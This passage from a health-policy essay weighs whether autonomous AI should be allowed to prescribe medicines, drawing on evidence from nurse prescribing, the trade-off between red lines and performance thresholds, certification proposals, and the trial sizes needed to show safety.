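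Participants in the PHTI workshop felt strongly that regulators should compare autonomous AI with the care people actually receive, since only about half of patients get the care that guidelines recommend. WHO reasoned in much the same way about tuberculosis X-rays, and this approach is fair to patients who would otherwise get nothing. But if regulators accept weaker evidence where care is poor, the least-tested software will go to the people who find it hardest to complain or get a second opinion. Robert Wachter, an American doctor who has written a book on AI in health care, expects care by AI alone to become medicine's "economy class". Emanuel and colleagues disagree, because they expect it to be better than care from a doctor.

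### Whether doctors are protecting their incomes

The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, argues that established professionals influence medical boards and legislatures "to protect their turf". It expects state licensing of AI prescribers to have the same problem, and thinks FDA approval would favour large companies that can afford the process. An August draft of the Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) would write into law a finding that states must not use regulation to protect the economic interests of people already doing the work.

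Doctors' organisations have a financial interest in these limits. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, told Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that "physicians have to be in the loop", and the AMA's members would lose paid work if they were not. That interest is weaker for tasks such as renewing a prescription outside an appointment, for which American doctors often receive nothing, so many would be glad to lose the work. Companies that want to sell AI prescriptions have at least as much money at stake. These motives are a reason to examine both sides' safety claims more carefully, but they don't show that the claims are false.

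The Cato Institute also argues that adults have a right to decide whom, or what, they consult about their health, so the law should not prevent them from choosing a bot. This argument doesn't depend on anyone's motives, and it is persuasive for advice. It is less persuasive for certificates, because the employer who relies on the driver's certificate did not choose the bot, and for antibiotics, because careless use breeds resistant bacteria that infect other people. Taken to its conclusion, the argument would let the driver buy metformin without a prescription. The Cato Institute does want to end the government's power to require prescriptions, but that would make AI prescribers largely unnecessary too.

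### How nurse prescribing turned out

Nurses have already tested the claim that only doctors can prescribe safely. In 2005 the British government announced that specially trained nurses and pharmacists would be able to prescribe almost any medicine. The chair of the British Medical Association's consultants' committee called the move irresponsible and dangerous, and predicted that patients would suffer.

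The evidence mostly contradicted that prediction. In 2016 Greg Weeks and colleagues reviewed 46 studies, covering more than 37,000 patients, in which nurses or pharmacists prescribed. Patients' blood pressure, blood sugar and cholesterol were at least as well controlled as under doctors' usual care. In 2000 Mary Mundinger and colleagues published an American trial that randomly assigned 1,316 patients to primary care from doctors or from nurse practitioners (nurses with advanced training). The nurse practitioners had the same authority to prescribe as the doctors. After six months, patients' health was similar in both groups.

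Some evidence also suggests that restrictions raise prices. Morris Kleiner and colleagues compared American states with different rules for nurse practitioners and reported in 2016 that stricter rules raised the price of a routine child check-up by 3% to 16%. They found no corresponding reduction in infant deaths or malpractice insurance premiums. One would expect this result if the rules protected doctors from competition more than they protected children.

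Other research is less favourable to nurses. David Chan and Yiqun Chen studied emergency departments run by the American health service for military veterans, where patients saw either a nurse practitioner or a doctor depending largely on who was on duty. In 2022 they reported that nurse practitioners' patients stayed 11% longer than doctors' patients and had 20% more preventable hospital admissions in the following month. However, the two professions' performance overlapped considerably, and a randomly chosen nurse practitioner would perform better than a randomly chosen doctor 38% of the time.

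The doctors' general warning was therefore wrong, but the safety of nurse prescribing depends on the task. Nurses did well with long-term conditions, where guidelines are clear and effects are easy to measure, and worse in emergency departments, where patients vary widely. In many of the studies that Weeks and colleagues reviewed, a doctor was also available to help. Britain started cautiously in the 1990s, with a short list of products for community nurses, and extended it over more than a decade.

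This history is a good reason to distrust doctors' predictions of disaster that are not based on trials. But the trials tested nurses, so they don't show that software can prescribe safely. A nurse can examine the driver, notice that something is wrong, and lose their nursing licence for carelessness. The history does show that researchers can test a claim about a reserved act with ordinary clinical trials, and that lawmakers can change the rule afterwards.

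### A red line or a performance threshold

The main alternative to a red line is a performance threshold, under which software could prescribe once it met an agreed standard. The FDA used such a threshold when it authorised IDx-DR for retinal screening.

Red lines are much easier to enforce than thresholds, because an inspector only has to check that a doctor issued the prescription. An inspector enforcing a threshold would need to know which version of the program ran, which patients it handled, how they fared, and how similar patients fared elsewhere. A health authority without reliable records or statisticians could not collect or analyse this information, and a company could claim to have passed a test that nobody could check.

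The disadvantage of a red line is that nothing in the rule prompts anyone to reconsider it. If software became much safer than doctors at renewing metformin, the ban would harm patients until lawmakers acted, and people who benefit from the ban would have a reason to delay them. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by giving the ban an expiry date, so that its defenders would have to justify it again with current evidence.

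A threshold is easier to adjust, but only if people agree on what to measure. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, an American industry group, asked whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy would be enough for a program that detects sepsis. "We don't know the answer to these questions," he said at a conference that Tanner covered. Specialists can agree fairly well on whether a retina is diseased, but prescriptions are harder to score because two good doctors may choose different drugs for the same patient.

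Participants in the PHTI workshop preferred to judge systems by patient outcomes, such as how long it takes to bring blood pressure under control. They also wanted minimum safety standards that would tighten if harmful events became more common. The flecainide trial suggests that regulators would also need to count falls, kidney damage and deaths, because a system could meet a blood-pressure target by prescribing too aggressively.

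Frequent model updates are a practical problem for any threshold. The Kenyan trial finished in July 2025 and its results appeared about a year later, when newer models had already overtaken the one it tested. Some PHTI participants therefore want regulators to approve a company's method for adjusting doses and let the company change the underlying model without a new application. That would be quicker, but a new model can apply the same method differently. A sensible compromise would be to require each update to pass a fixed set of difficult cases before release, and then to monitor the first patients closely.

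Several proposals borrow from the way doctors qualify. *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, published by Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes one in which an AI system would take board examinations, complete a supervised "residency" in accredited centres, and then work within a defined scope of practice. *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools* (Craven, 2026) reports a similar plan from Bakul Patel and David Blumenthal for supervised practice and regular reassessment. Patel works for Google, which would be among the companies assessed. Bergman, another proponent quoted by Penn LDI, wants Congress to create a federal office, funded by fees from developers, to certify autonomous clinical AI against a performance standard.

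These plans would not remove special interests from the decision. Doctors who helped to set the standard could make it impossibly high, and an office funded by developers' fees might make it too low. Publishing the standard and each system's results would at least let outsiders see whether it was too high or too low.

### What autonomous prescribing would have to show

Bertalan Mesko, a doctor who writes about the future of medicine, favours giving AI as much autonomy as the evidence justifies. In *What Would It Take For AI To Prescribe Medications Without Human Supervision?*, Mesko (2026) lists four requirements. The table adds what could count as meeting each one if software renewed the driver's metformin.

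| Requirement | What could count as meeting it |
|---|---|
| A defined scope of practice | A public list of the drugs and patients the system may handle, and tests showing that it refuses all others |
| Convincing clinical evidence | A randomised trial in which patients do no worse than under ordinary care, within a margin set in advance |
| Recognising when a person is needed | Test cases with a hidden danger, such as failing kidneys, nearly all of which the system passes to a doctor |
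| Clear liability | A named party that must pay for injuries, with insurance in force before the first patient |

Scope is the easiest thing to limit. One of Utah's pilots, for acne, covers only a set list of treatments applied to the skin and excludes tablets.

Clinical evidence will take the longest, because serious harm from common medicines is rare. Suppose treatment fails for 2% of patients under ordinary care, and regulators would accept a system that was worse by at most half a percentage point. If the system is in fact as good as ordinary care, the number of patients needed in each group for an 80% chance of showing this is roughly:

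7.85 × 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 0.005² ≈ 12,300

The trial would need about 24,600 patients in all, more than twice as many as the Kenyan trial and about 40 times the number of renewals that Utah's AI had completed by September. Studying rarer outcomes would take more patients, and Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would have taken over 100,000. A company that hopes to renew millions of prescriptions could recruit that many, particularly if doctors kept approving each renewal in the comparison group.

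Someone must also choose the margin, because statistics cannot determine it. A margin of half a percentage point would allow up to 50 additional treatment failures among 10,000 patients. That may be reasonable where patients would otherwise go months without treatment, but unacceptable in a city where they can see a doctor the next day.

Testing whether the system refers cases to a person when it should requires far fewer patients, because researchers can write the cases themselves. They could take the record of someone in the driver's position and worsen the kidney result, add a drug that interacts badly with metformin, or remove the blood test. Removing the test matters most, because a system may respond well to an abnormal result but fail to detect that a result is missing. In a survey of 136 American prescribers, respondents would not permit autonomous prescribing unless the system passed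 cases to a person when its confidence was low.

The PHTI participants disagreed about which patients should come first. Some would begin with low-risk patients, such as a van driver who takes one common medicine and has had a recent blood test. These patients would come to little harm but would also gain little. Others would move quickly to people with several illnesses and no regular doctor, who have the most to gain from software that works but are also in the most danger from a wrong prescription.
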